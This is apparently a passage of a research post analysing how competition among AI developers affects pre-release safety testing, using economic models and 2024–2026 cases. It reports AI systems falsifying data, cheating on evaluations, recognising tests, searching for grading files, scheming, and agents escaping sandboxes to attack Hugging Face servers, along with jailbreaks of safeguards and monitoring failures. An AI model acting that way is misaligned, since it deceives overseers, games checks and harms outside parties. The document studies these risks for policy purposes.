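This is roughly the pattern to expect if developers have some idea of each other's release dates. While testers were working on GPT-4.5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Astra, a strong rival model was about to appear, and OpenAI could still hope to be first. For most of the time that testers had o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the rival's model was already out, so OpenAI had less to gain from hurrying.

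The last two rows are harder to explain, because the windows were only 6 and 8 days even though no strong rival had appeared for months. OpenAI may have expected one soon, but that could explain almost any short window.

Longer testing could also cause a longer gap between rivals' releases, since a developer that tests for an extra two weeks will release its model two weeks later. With eight cases and several possible ways to sort them, some pattern was likely to appear by chance. These eight cases cannot establish that the timing of rivals' releases affects how long testers get, but the relationship is worth checking against future testing windows.

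### Leaders, followers and the cost of a failure

A leader with a wide lead should test longest. GPT-4 fits that pattern, since OpenAI tested it for about six months and it then led for almost a year, but it is only one case. The best second case would be the full version of o1, which had the largest lead since GPT-4's when OpenAI released it in December 2024. However, the list by miclchen has no testing window for that release, and METR published its report on o1 almost two months afterwards.

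Followers should test longer than tied firms if their next release can only bring them level with the leader. xAI, which has never led, reported the longest access of any company in the survey. Google reported longer access than OpenAI, but it is harder to classify as a leader or a follower because Gemini 2.5 Pro took the lead in March 2025 and lost it in April.

Other followers don't fit the prediction. Anthropic was behind the leader when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the documented outside testing windows were all 8 days or less. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside safety testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, although all three companies were also behind. These companies may have tested their models thoroughly themselves, or they may have thought they had little to lose from a bad release, in which case the prediction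 doesn't apply to them.

The ladder model also predicts more testing when a failure would hurt the developer more. Astra is the best example, because OpenAI judged it to be its first model to reach the highest level of cyberattack ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen and test protections.

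Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, had only three days with Astra despite the long delay before its release. Apollo's access alone suggests that OpenAI rushed its most dangerous model, but the total delay suggests the opposite. OpenAI's safety rules required stronger safeguards for Astra, so the delay also doesn't show how long the company would have tested it without that requirement.

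### How much testing fits into a day

Apollo was able to run large-scale automated tests in three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo then ran the task another 20,000 times with instructions that explained the harm false data would cause, and found no falsification.

Apollo still thought the low rates of bad behaviour it found were weak evidence about whether the model was safe. In 41 per cent of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested, so it might have behaved differently in real use. Running the same tests thousands more times would not remove that doubt. Apollo would have needed time to design tests that the model was less likely to recognise.

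Apollo also lacked time to design tests for Claude Opus 4.6. It received a first version 12 days before the release and a second one two days later, though miclchen notes that its testing window was shorter. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

Other serious problems take only hours to find. The UK institute repeatedly found ways to get past GPT-5.6 Sol's protections against cyberattacks, often within hours. These worked across many different requests. OpenAI fixed each flaw the institute reported, but the institute expected to find more. In such cases, a longer testing window helps mainly if the developer uses the time to fix what the testers find.

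METR (2026) had a different difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take people. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, but over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

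Releases can become less safe even if the testing window stays the same length, because each day of testing is less informative when models cheat or recognise tests. In the formula, this means a lower k. If k halved, a tied firm in the earlier example would test for 3.7 weeks instead of 3.2, but the expected loss left at release would double from 20 to 40 per cent.

The dates of outside access can understate how much testing a model received, because they don't reflect the testers' experience or the computing power used. The companies that tried to get past GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards had worked with OpenAI on many earlier models, so they did not have to start from scratch. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100, an AI chip, to run automated searches for weaknesses.

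### The drop after GPT-4

Outside testers got months before a release in 2023 and early 2024 but have had days or weeks since, the largest change in the record. Competition became closer over the same period. GPT-4 had no equal for almost a year, while later leaders usually had a rival a few points behind. Comparing only the start and end of this period supports the ladder model.

GPT-4o makes that explanation less convincing. When OpenAI released it in May 2024, the company was only about 1 point ahead of Anthropic, and outside red-teamers had had about ten weeks with the model. Four months later, OpenAI was 1 point behind Anthropic, and METR had 6 days with o1-preview. The gap was about the same size both times, so it can't explain the drop in testing time.

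Part of that drop comes from comparing different things. The ten weeks cover a programme with many testers and several versions of the model, while the six days cover one organisation's access to one version. The kind of testing also changed. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited experts to explore the model and describe what they found, which is slow. Evaluators now use automated tests that they have already run on earlier models.

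The published dates show no clear overall fall in outside testers' time since September 2024. The median was 7 days for the first six testing windows from that date and 8 days for the latest six. The testers who told Axios that they were getting far less time may still be right about their own work.

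## What have developers done and promised when a rival was close?

Insiders have described three times when OpenAI rushed or neglected safety work before a release. They blamed competition for one and said the company put the release date first in the other two. OpenAI has since withheld a model on safety grounds, and Anthropic has called for the whole industry to slow down, although neither had a wide lead at the time. In September 2026, both signed a White House accord that calls for audits but sets no limit on speed.

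### Three hurried releases

OpenAI was about 1 point ahead of Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it released GPT-4o in May 2024. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* reports that OpenAI's safety team had little time to test the model and that the company sent out launch party invitations before the team ran its tests. An insider said, "We basically failed at the process."

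Outside red-teamers had worked with versions of GPT-4o for about ten weeks, so the complaint is probably about the last stage, when OpenAI's own team tested the model. The invitations suggest that OpenAI had set the release date before it knew the test results. Tests can stop a bad release only if the company is willing to postpone it. The insider did not mention any rival OpenAI was trying to beat.

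OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 after giving some testers only days to test it. Windows Central describes the shorter tests as an attempt to stay ahead of new competitors such as DeepSeek. By Epoch's measure, however, Google had already overtaken OpenAI in March with Gemini 2.5 Pro and was 2 points ahead.

One person who knew how OpenAI tested o3 gave a slightly different reason, saying the company wanted it out faster because there was more demand for the technology. In the testing formula, higher demand raises the value of the release (G) and shortens testing even if no rival is near. A developer that hurries only because customers are waiting isn't cutting corners, since that requires a rival. Demand and rivalry are hard to separate in practice, because a customer who can't get o3 may go to Google.

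OpenAI's answer was to automate testing. GPT-4's testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into their work. They would have had to work about three times as fast to find them in the three weeks that METR had with o3, and twelve times as fast to find them in five days. Automation could speed up existing tests that much, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

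The third account concerns OpenAI's testing in 2026. According to a New York Times report reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), two employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

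OpenAI tested these models but neglected to guard the tests. Testing a model that can attack other computers creates its own risk, which the formula leaves out. Without proper monitoring, longer testing would have increased that risk.

In the formula, the firm chooses how long to test, and that determines the release date. If a firm fixes the date first and training overruns by a week, it has one week less to test. A tied firm in the earlier example would then test for 2.2 weeks instead of 3.2, and the expected loss left at release would rise from 20 to 33 per cent.

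OpenAI may have chosen its dates with rivals in mind, but no rival appears in the executives' reported answer. Joshua Saxe, an outsider who is chief technology officer of Abundant Security, described OpenAI as a lab that had grown very fast and cared more about beating competitors than about securing its infrastructure, according to a Chinese summary of the report by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes every safety report seriously and had slowed some of its AI development.

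OpenAI was probably leading the index when its executives replied, because the attacks were public by August 2026 and the emails were months older. The company had led since December 2025 and was 4 points ahead of Anthropic in early June. In the ladder model, a leader has less reason to hurry than a tied firm, so this case counts slightly against the model.

### Holding a model back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month, already had the highest score on the index.

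This fits the ladder model, in which a leader risks less by waiting. OpenAI kept the top score for another six weeks, until Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

However, OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to fear another failure. It faced a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, and the Times published the employees' warnings the day after the company confirmed its decision. That same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. OpenAI was reportedly still looking for at least $30 billion from private investors. A developer would hold back a doubtful model if it felt safely ahead or if it feared another scandal, so OpenAI's decision does not show which reason mattered more.

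### Why some cases become public

All three accounts of hurried safety work include complaints about how OpenAI handled it. Employees who think their company tested a model properly have little reason to contact a reporter. A rushed release that does no visible harm may also stay secret. The emails became news only after OpenAI's models had attacked other organisations.

News reports can therefore miss most cases of corner-cutting and still exaggerate the role of competition. Suppose developers make 20 releases with a close rival and 20 without one, and rush five in each group. Reporters might uncover four of the five rushed releases with a close rival, because rivalry is a ready explanation, but only one of the five without. Rushing would seem four times as common under competition, even though competition had no effect.

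OpenAI may also stand out partly because it attracts more attention. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models left test environments and attacked outside computers, according to 杨, although OpenAI had the most incidents that it considered alarming. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its approach to safety, said the problem was partly OpenAI's own but that other AI companies were not much better.

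Reports of restraint are also selective. A company can improve its reputation by announcing that it held back a model for safety, but outsiders don't notice a two-week delay to a model they didn't know about. The best remedy is to choose which releases to study by date, regardless of what happened afterwards. The testing windows published in system cards come closer to such a sample, although developers still decide which dates to disclose.

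### A rule that depends on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards that a dangerous model needs. In April 2025, OpenAI revised it to allow the company to adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

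The argument for such a clause is that one more unsafe model adds little danger if criminals can already use a rival's. This is reasonable for misuse if the two models have similar abilities. It doesn't work for loss of control, because a second badly controlled model can also escape. If each model had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 19 per cent.

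If every developer had a clause like OpenAI's and used it freely, the least careful company could lower the standard for all of them, much as all players end up equally loose in Polborn's model. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

If OpenAI would have kept the stricter requirement without a rival, using the clause would count as cutting corners, even though the company's rules allow it. The clause takes effect only after the rival's release, when OpenAI can no longer be first.

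### Calls to slow down together

Leaders of AI companies have also said they would favor slowing down if their rivals did too. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

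Both companies were behind OpenAI at the time, and a pause by everyone would have kept them there, so neither man was asking for a chance to catch up. But they also risked nothing by answering this way, since nobody had proposed an agreement that would hold them to a pause.

In June 2026, the month Anthropic took the lead with Fable 5, Amodei called for the government to require technical testing of frontier models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Anthropic had previously supported laws that required developers to be open about their safety work. In the ladder model, a rule that makes every firm test for the same length of time removes the main disadvantage of being careful, because no rival can get ahead by testing less.

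Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that companies should increase their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which made progress much faster. The other was that in the attack on Hugging Face, a large group of OpenAI's agents had acted together against targets that nobody had told them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

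In his view, a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Researchers could not have learned much about those dangers by studying them. In the testing formula, k was too low for extra time to be worth much. He now considers an extra year or two valuable because current models show many of the problems that researchers need to solve.

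Gaining that much time would require a drastic slowdown, according to Gan's model. Computing power keeps growing, so halving the share of it that labs use for capability research adds only about four months to an 18-month race. To add a year, labs would have to cut the share from 50 to about 8 per cent, and to add two years, to less than 2 per cent.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
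2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, but regardless of what its rivals did. By November, it had begun working with such evaluators. These evaluators could make a joint slowdown easier, but only if rivals learned what the evaluators saw. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms hold back only if they can soon tell when a rival speeds up.

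The promise also does not require Anthropic to delay a release, and it did not stop the company from leaving the UK AI Security Institute out of the testing of Mythos 5.1 that same month.

Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for pacing, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools pacing would require. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies.

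The agreement would help followers if it slowed only the leaders, and would protect the leaders' positions if it slowed everyone. Musk's company xAI was 6.3 points behind the leader in August. If leaders had to slow from 14 points a year to 7 while followers continued at full speed, the gap would shrink by 7 points a year and xAI would catch up in just under 11 months. If everyone had to slow to 7 points a year, the gap would stay at 6.3 points.

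### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies to set up four layers of controls, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
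2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees this work and receives the reports.

None of the four layers sets a minimum testing time. A developer could give outside testers three days with a new model and still comply if its auditor found that the controls worked. The accord could make it harder to ignore warnings like those from OpenAI's employees in 2026, because the board committee must ensure the company fixes the problems its teams and auditors identify.

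President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But the auditors report to each company's own board, and rivals would not necessarily see their findings. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually lead them to share more.

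Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump said the companies themselves were at stake if something went wrong. That pressure existed before the accord, as OpenAI already faced a lawsuit and Anthropic had warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself were all necessary because the public suffers the harm from unsafe decisions. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both described the accord as a start. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

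The signatories include five of the eight developers closest to the frontier in August. The other three, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Chinese and were four to six months behind. If American developers tested for much longer, these companies would have more time to catch up.

Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain just as much from speeding up. The audits could lower the risk of disaster if they led labs to put more effort into safety, although labs in the model offset part of that benefit by doing more capability research.

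### Restraint and the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could develop AI. He still considered a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable.

Amodei also explains in the essay why Anthropic wants to lead. He calls its strategy a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that careful practices are possible and puts pressure on others to copy them. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. In the testing formula, a developer that loses staff when it is careless has a larger L, so competition for staff could lengthen testing.

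Amodei says setting an example works best for the leading company, but he admits being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic leads its rivals into both races at once and could set the same example from second place.

The table compares what companies said or did with their position on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time.

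| Date in 2026 | Company | Statement or action | Position | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Google DeepMind | Would favour a pause | 2 points behind | Every competitor pauses |
| January | Anthropic | Would prefer a pause | At least 2 points behind | Every competitor pauses |
| June | Anthropic | Called for required testing | Took the lead by 0.8 points | The law applies to all |
| September | Anthropic | Promised embedded evaluators | Roughly level with OpenAI | None |
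| September | OpenAI | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Highest score | None stated |

Followers made only conditional statements, while the two companies at the front acted without waiting for others. This somewhat supports the idea that restraint is easier for a leader. But both companies acted after the attack on Hugging Face, which gave every developer more reason to fear a failure of its own. The two were also close to each other, and in the ladder model, tied firms are the ones that hurry.

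The index may also be the wrong measure of a lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, citing the company's profits and planned stock market listing. OpenAI took the lead in capability that same month. A company that leads in sales may be able to afford a delay even if its best model is not the most capable.

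Restraint can also change a company's competitive position. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. If careful developers release later, they will tend to fall behind, so followers could look more careful than leaders even if being behind had no effect on how long a company tested.

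## Where do successive AI releases depart from the ladder?

In the ladder model, a new product earns nothing and harms nobody until the firm releases it. Frontier developers use their best models internally before releasing them, so those models can benefit the developer or cause harm before release. Developers also depart from the ladder by choosing how big a step each release will be, starting tests before training ends, and using one model to help build the next. Some of these departures would hide a real effect of competition on testing, while others could make an effect appear where there is none.

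### Models that work before their release

Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without a public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says it lasts for weeks or months. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) had predicted that companies would use the most advanced future systems themselves before anyone else could.

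The gap between developers' released models can therefore differ from the gap between their best internal models. Two developers with equally capable internal models will look months apart if one releases months before the other. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, so METR could have compared them. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) avoids inviting comparisons between the companies. Any of the companies could also have left the project at any point without anyone announcing it.

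Random errors in measuring the gap make any real link between gaps and testing times look weaker than it is. The near-zero correlation for the five OpenAI models that METR tested is therefore weaker evidence against the first prediction, that testing times shrink as the gap closes.

Internal use also reduces the loss from waiting. If a developer gets half of a step's value by using the model internally, delaying the release holds up only the other half, and the formula gives 1.4 more weeks of testing. The increase is the same for tied firms and followers, so the difference between them doesn't change.

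A developer might decide never to release a model. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or whether to train new ones at all.

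OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

The two companies were roughly level that month, so the first prediction implies that they should have been hurrying. Holding models back counts against that prediction but fits the fifth, that developers test longer when a failure would harm them more. Some of Mills's anonymous sources feared that executives would put profits before safety. If they do, the restraint may not last.

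### When the test itself does the damage

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that month that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it never intended to release. The prototype therefore had no pre-release testing period that competition could have shortened.

The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they turned a tool for installing software into a message board and a route to the internet. They were stuck on problems that might have had no solution. Before the attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for answers on other companies' computers and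 eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI had several chances to stop them. One of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. The company already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

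Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", as Axios reported. He thinks a capable model with bad aims will already do damage during training or internal tests. METR's findings partly support him. METR concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that they could not have kept a large one hidden from an active investigation.

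The testing formula can include this danger. If each week of testing brings an expected loss of m, the firm stops at:

T* = (1/k) · ln(kL / (δG + m))

If m equals a tied firm's weekly cost of delay, a tied firm tests for 1.8 weeks instead of 3.2, and a follower that can only draw level tests for 2.2 instead of 4.1. The difference falls from 0.9 weeks to 0.4, which makes it harder to confirm the third prediction, that such followers test longer than tied firms. Better isolation and monitoring would lower m and make longer testing worthwhile again.

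Developers can also cut back on safety without releasing anything. Anthropic once promised to pause the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. It weakened that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), when it was at least 2 points behind the leader. A list of testing windows would not show such a change. Laws in California and New York, and the EU's Code of Practice, cover the period before release by requiring developers to plan for and report on the risks of internal use.

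### Small steps and short windows

Every step on the ladder is the same size, and the formula treats each product as if nobody had tested anything like it before. But AI developers can release a small improvement whenever they have one. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about five months.

Testing a small change doesn't have to take long. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box queries might be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in ability might call for grey-box access, and a complete change of level might call for white-box access. Developers can also reuse old tests. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals) that testers had found in earlier models, then looked for new ones.

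In the formula, testing time stays the same if a smaller step halves both the value of the step and the possible loss. But if earlier tests have covered most of the danger, the possible loss might fall to a quarter while the value falls only to half. A tied firm then tests for 1.8 weeks instead of 3.2, and the expected loss left at release is half what it was.

Testing before a release may be short because the model changed little or because the developer cut corners. To tell which, an outsider would need to compare releases by the same developer that involved similar amounts of change, some with a close rival and some without. The outsider could measure change by how far the model beat the developer's previous best score and whether it reached a new danger level under the company's rules. If testing is short after small changes whether or not a rival is close, the small changes explain it.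 If equally large changes get less testing when a rival is close, the developer is probably cutting corners.

Small changes can't explain two of the shortest outside testing windows in the record, for o1-preview and Astra. OpenAI released o1-preview alongside the smaller o1-mini, which scored 7.6 points above the company's previous best, and Astra reached a new danger level. It is harder to tell whether a close rival shortens testing after equally large changes, because there are too few cases to compare.

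Tied developers may release smaller improvements more often, because each one might win back the lead. Short windows would then coincide with narrow gaps between developers even if nobody skipped a test, making the ladder model's first prediction look more accurate than it is.

Staged releases complicate the fourth prediction, that testing windows shrink when a rival is about to release. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers before offering them more widely. A developer that can announce a limited release before its rival and keep testing doesn't have to cut testing short to be first.

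### Testing that doesn't delay the release

As with GPT-5, testing that runs alongside development need not delay the release, and Apollo wants outsiders to do more of it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that they examine a model's development as well as the finished product, in three ways:

1. They test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The developer can run the tests itself and send back the results, or let the evaluators query the checkpoints directly.
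2. They inspect the training data, including the tasks the model practised on and what earned it a reward.
3. They review the developer's decisions, such as what it changed after noticing bad behaviour.

The assessments would run in parallel with training, so Apollo expects them not to delay releases. METR thinks periodic reviews of a whole company are a more promising way to address risks from misaligned models than tests of one model at its release.

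In the earlier example, if a tied firm or a follower that can only draw level completes slightly more than four weeks' worth of testing before training ends, it needs no window. Position on the ladder then has no effect on the window, and a firm with a window of zero may still have tested very thoroughly. The effects described in the first, third and fourth predictions all shrink towards zero.

Early and automated testing would not help much, however, if models recognised the tests. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests 1 to 2 per cent of the time. The rate was 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Some models searched for the files that would grade their work.

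A deceptive model that recognises tests could look harmless in all of them, as Apollo Research has warned, so more testing would not reveal the danger. If half of a tied firm's possible loss comes from such dangers, the firm tests for 1.8 weeks instead of 3.2, because further tests would find less. The expected loss at release rises from 20 to 70 per cent of the original. The firm would test less even without a close rival. Followers would reduce their testing by the same number of weeks, so the third prediction would still hold, but a general fall in testing times would be weak evidence about competition.

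Testing checkpoints might reveal some of these dangers. Apollo is concerned about scheming, in which an AI pursues its own aims and hides them from its developers. An earlier version of a model may still show what it is doing, even if the finished model might be good at hiding it. Apollo is very uncertain about this but considers it likely.

Developers could also destroy the evidence by accident. If a developer sees alarming reasoning and trains the model on more pleasant examples, the reasoning may disappear while the aim behind it remains. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to review the developer's decisions as well. It has the impression that developers' alignment teams are already rushed and short of resources during training, so tests moved to that stage may be rushed too.

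Some tests are also becoming more expensive to build, even though automation makes existing ones cheap to rerun. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

### When models speed up research

In the one-step model, a lead brings a higher profit but doesn't make the next innovation easier. A lead in AI may do both, if the best model helps its developer build the next one.

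METR found that agents were doing significant engineering work inside AI companies in early 2026. On software projects where progress was easy to check, they completed work that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, which research also requires. The agents' engineering work could help an early lead grow, though METR's findings don't show by how much.

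Suppose two developers are level and each improves by 14 points a year. If one developer's models speed up its progress by 20 per cent, it will be 2.8 points ahead after a year. Public scores don't show a leader pulling away like this, since the median lead lasted only about seven weeks. The effect may still be small, rivals may get similar help from their own models, or the leader may not have released its best model.

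If a step up the ladder also speeds up a firm's research, the step is worth more than the extra sales it brings. Suppose this adds 0.5 to a tied firm's gain of 1 from taking the lead. The firm then tests for 2.4 weeks instead of 3.2. A leader that would otherwise gain nothing from another step, and so have no reason to hurry, would now gain 0.5 and stop testing after 4.6 weeks. This strengthens the first prediction, because tied firms hurry more, and weakens the second, because a wide lead no longer removes the pressure to hurry.

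That calculation assumes that the firm has to release the model to get the benefit. If its own researchers can use the model as soon as training ends, testing before release doesn't delay its research, and a tied firm goes back to testing for 3.2 weeks. The firm is then under pressure to cut any tests it would otherwise run before letting its own staff and agents use the model, so it could test for a reasonable time before release and still have skipped the tests that mattered most.

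OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack shows how much caution inside a company can slow research. OpenAI said that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity". It paused some frontier training for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. Some smaller experiments were still on hold in September. These delays slowed future models as well as Astra, so the time between Astra's completion and its release is only part of what OpenAI gave up.

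### What fast copying does to the formulas

AI developers can copy each other in at least two ways. They can train a model on a rival's outputs (distillation) or start from a model whose weights anyone can download. Both raise the imitation rate, h, in the one-step model. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI warned that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities.

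In the model by Aghion and colleagues, a higher h lowers a tied firm's effort because a lead doesn't last as long:

n₀ = −h + √(h² + 2(π₁ − π₀))

With a leader's profit of 1 and a tied profit of 0.4, raising h from 0.1 to 1 changes this from −0.1 + √1.21 = 1.00 to −1 + √2.2 = 0.48. The next table also gives the follower's effort, and the testing times if k and kL/δ stay at 0.5 and 5. It assumes that followers can draw level with the leader but not overtake it.

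| Imitation rate (h) | Tied firm's effort | Follower's effort | Tied firm's testing (weeks) | Follower's testing (weeks) | Share of time tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 27% |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 80% |

At an imitation rate of 2, a lead lasts about five and a half months on average, compared with 16 months at a rate of 0.1. The higher rate is closer to what has happened in AI, where open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026. But developers also catch up through their own research, so the lag doesn't measure copying alone.

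Fast copying therefore makes close races more common, but tied firms test for longer because they gain less from getting ahead. This longer testing weakens the first prediction. The third prediction barely changes, since followers still test for 0.8 weeks longer than tied firms at the highest rate in the table. If δ also fell because a tied firm's rival was making less effort, tied firms would test for even longer.

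A developer can slow copying by keeping a strong model off the market, as leaders do in one variant of the ladder model, because rivals can't distil the model from public outputs until it is released. This delay lengthens testing before release, especially for a leader, though the real motive may be secrecy.

Outside testing can help copiers. Apollo notes that a model's raw written reasoning is valuable to rivals that want to distil the model, if they can get enough of it. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several AI companies might accidentally pass on what they have learned. A developer that fears leaks may therefore give testers little access, even if it is in no hurry. That would look like shallower testing, the second form of cutting corners.

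Apollo suggests keeping the analysis on the developer's own computers and limiting how much data can leave them. This works for training data and long records of reasoning, which are useful only in bulk. An evaluator could remember a new training method after reading two sentences, so developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect such methods.

### Release dates that rivals don't set

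A developer in the ladder model can release whenever it chooses to stop testing. A real developer also needs enough computing power to serve its customers. Suppose the chips for this won't be free until four weeks after training ends. A tied firm might as well test for all four weeks instead of the 3.2 it would otherwise choose, while a follower that can only draw level would test for 4.1. Their testing windows would be almost the same, even though competition still affected how long each wanted to test.

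Testing and monitoring also need computing power. After the attack, OpenAI said it was putting significantly more computing power into checking models' written reasoning. A developer that is short of chips may therefore test less, even if no rival is close.

A legal deadline could shorten or lengthen testing. If a new rule exempted every model released in the next two weeks, any developer that had planned to test for longer would have a reason to stop early. If a government review took six weeks, developers could keep testing during it without further delaying release. The exemption deadline would affect leaders and followers alike, so several developers might shorten their testing at once without reacting to one another.

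The US government affected one release in 2026, when it asked OpenAI to begin GPT-5.6's release with a small group of partners. OpenAI delayed Astra because of its own safety rules, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. A test of the ladder model that included either delay would understate competition's effect on testing unless the researcher also recorded why the developer waited.
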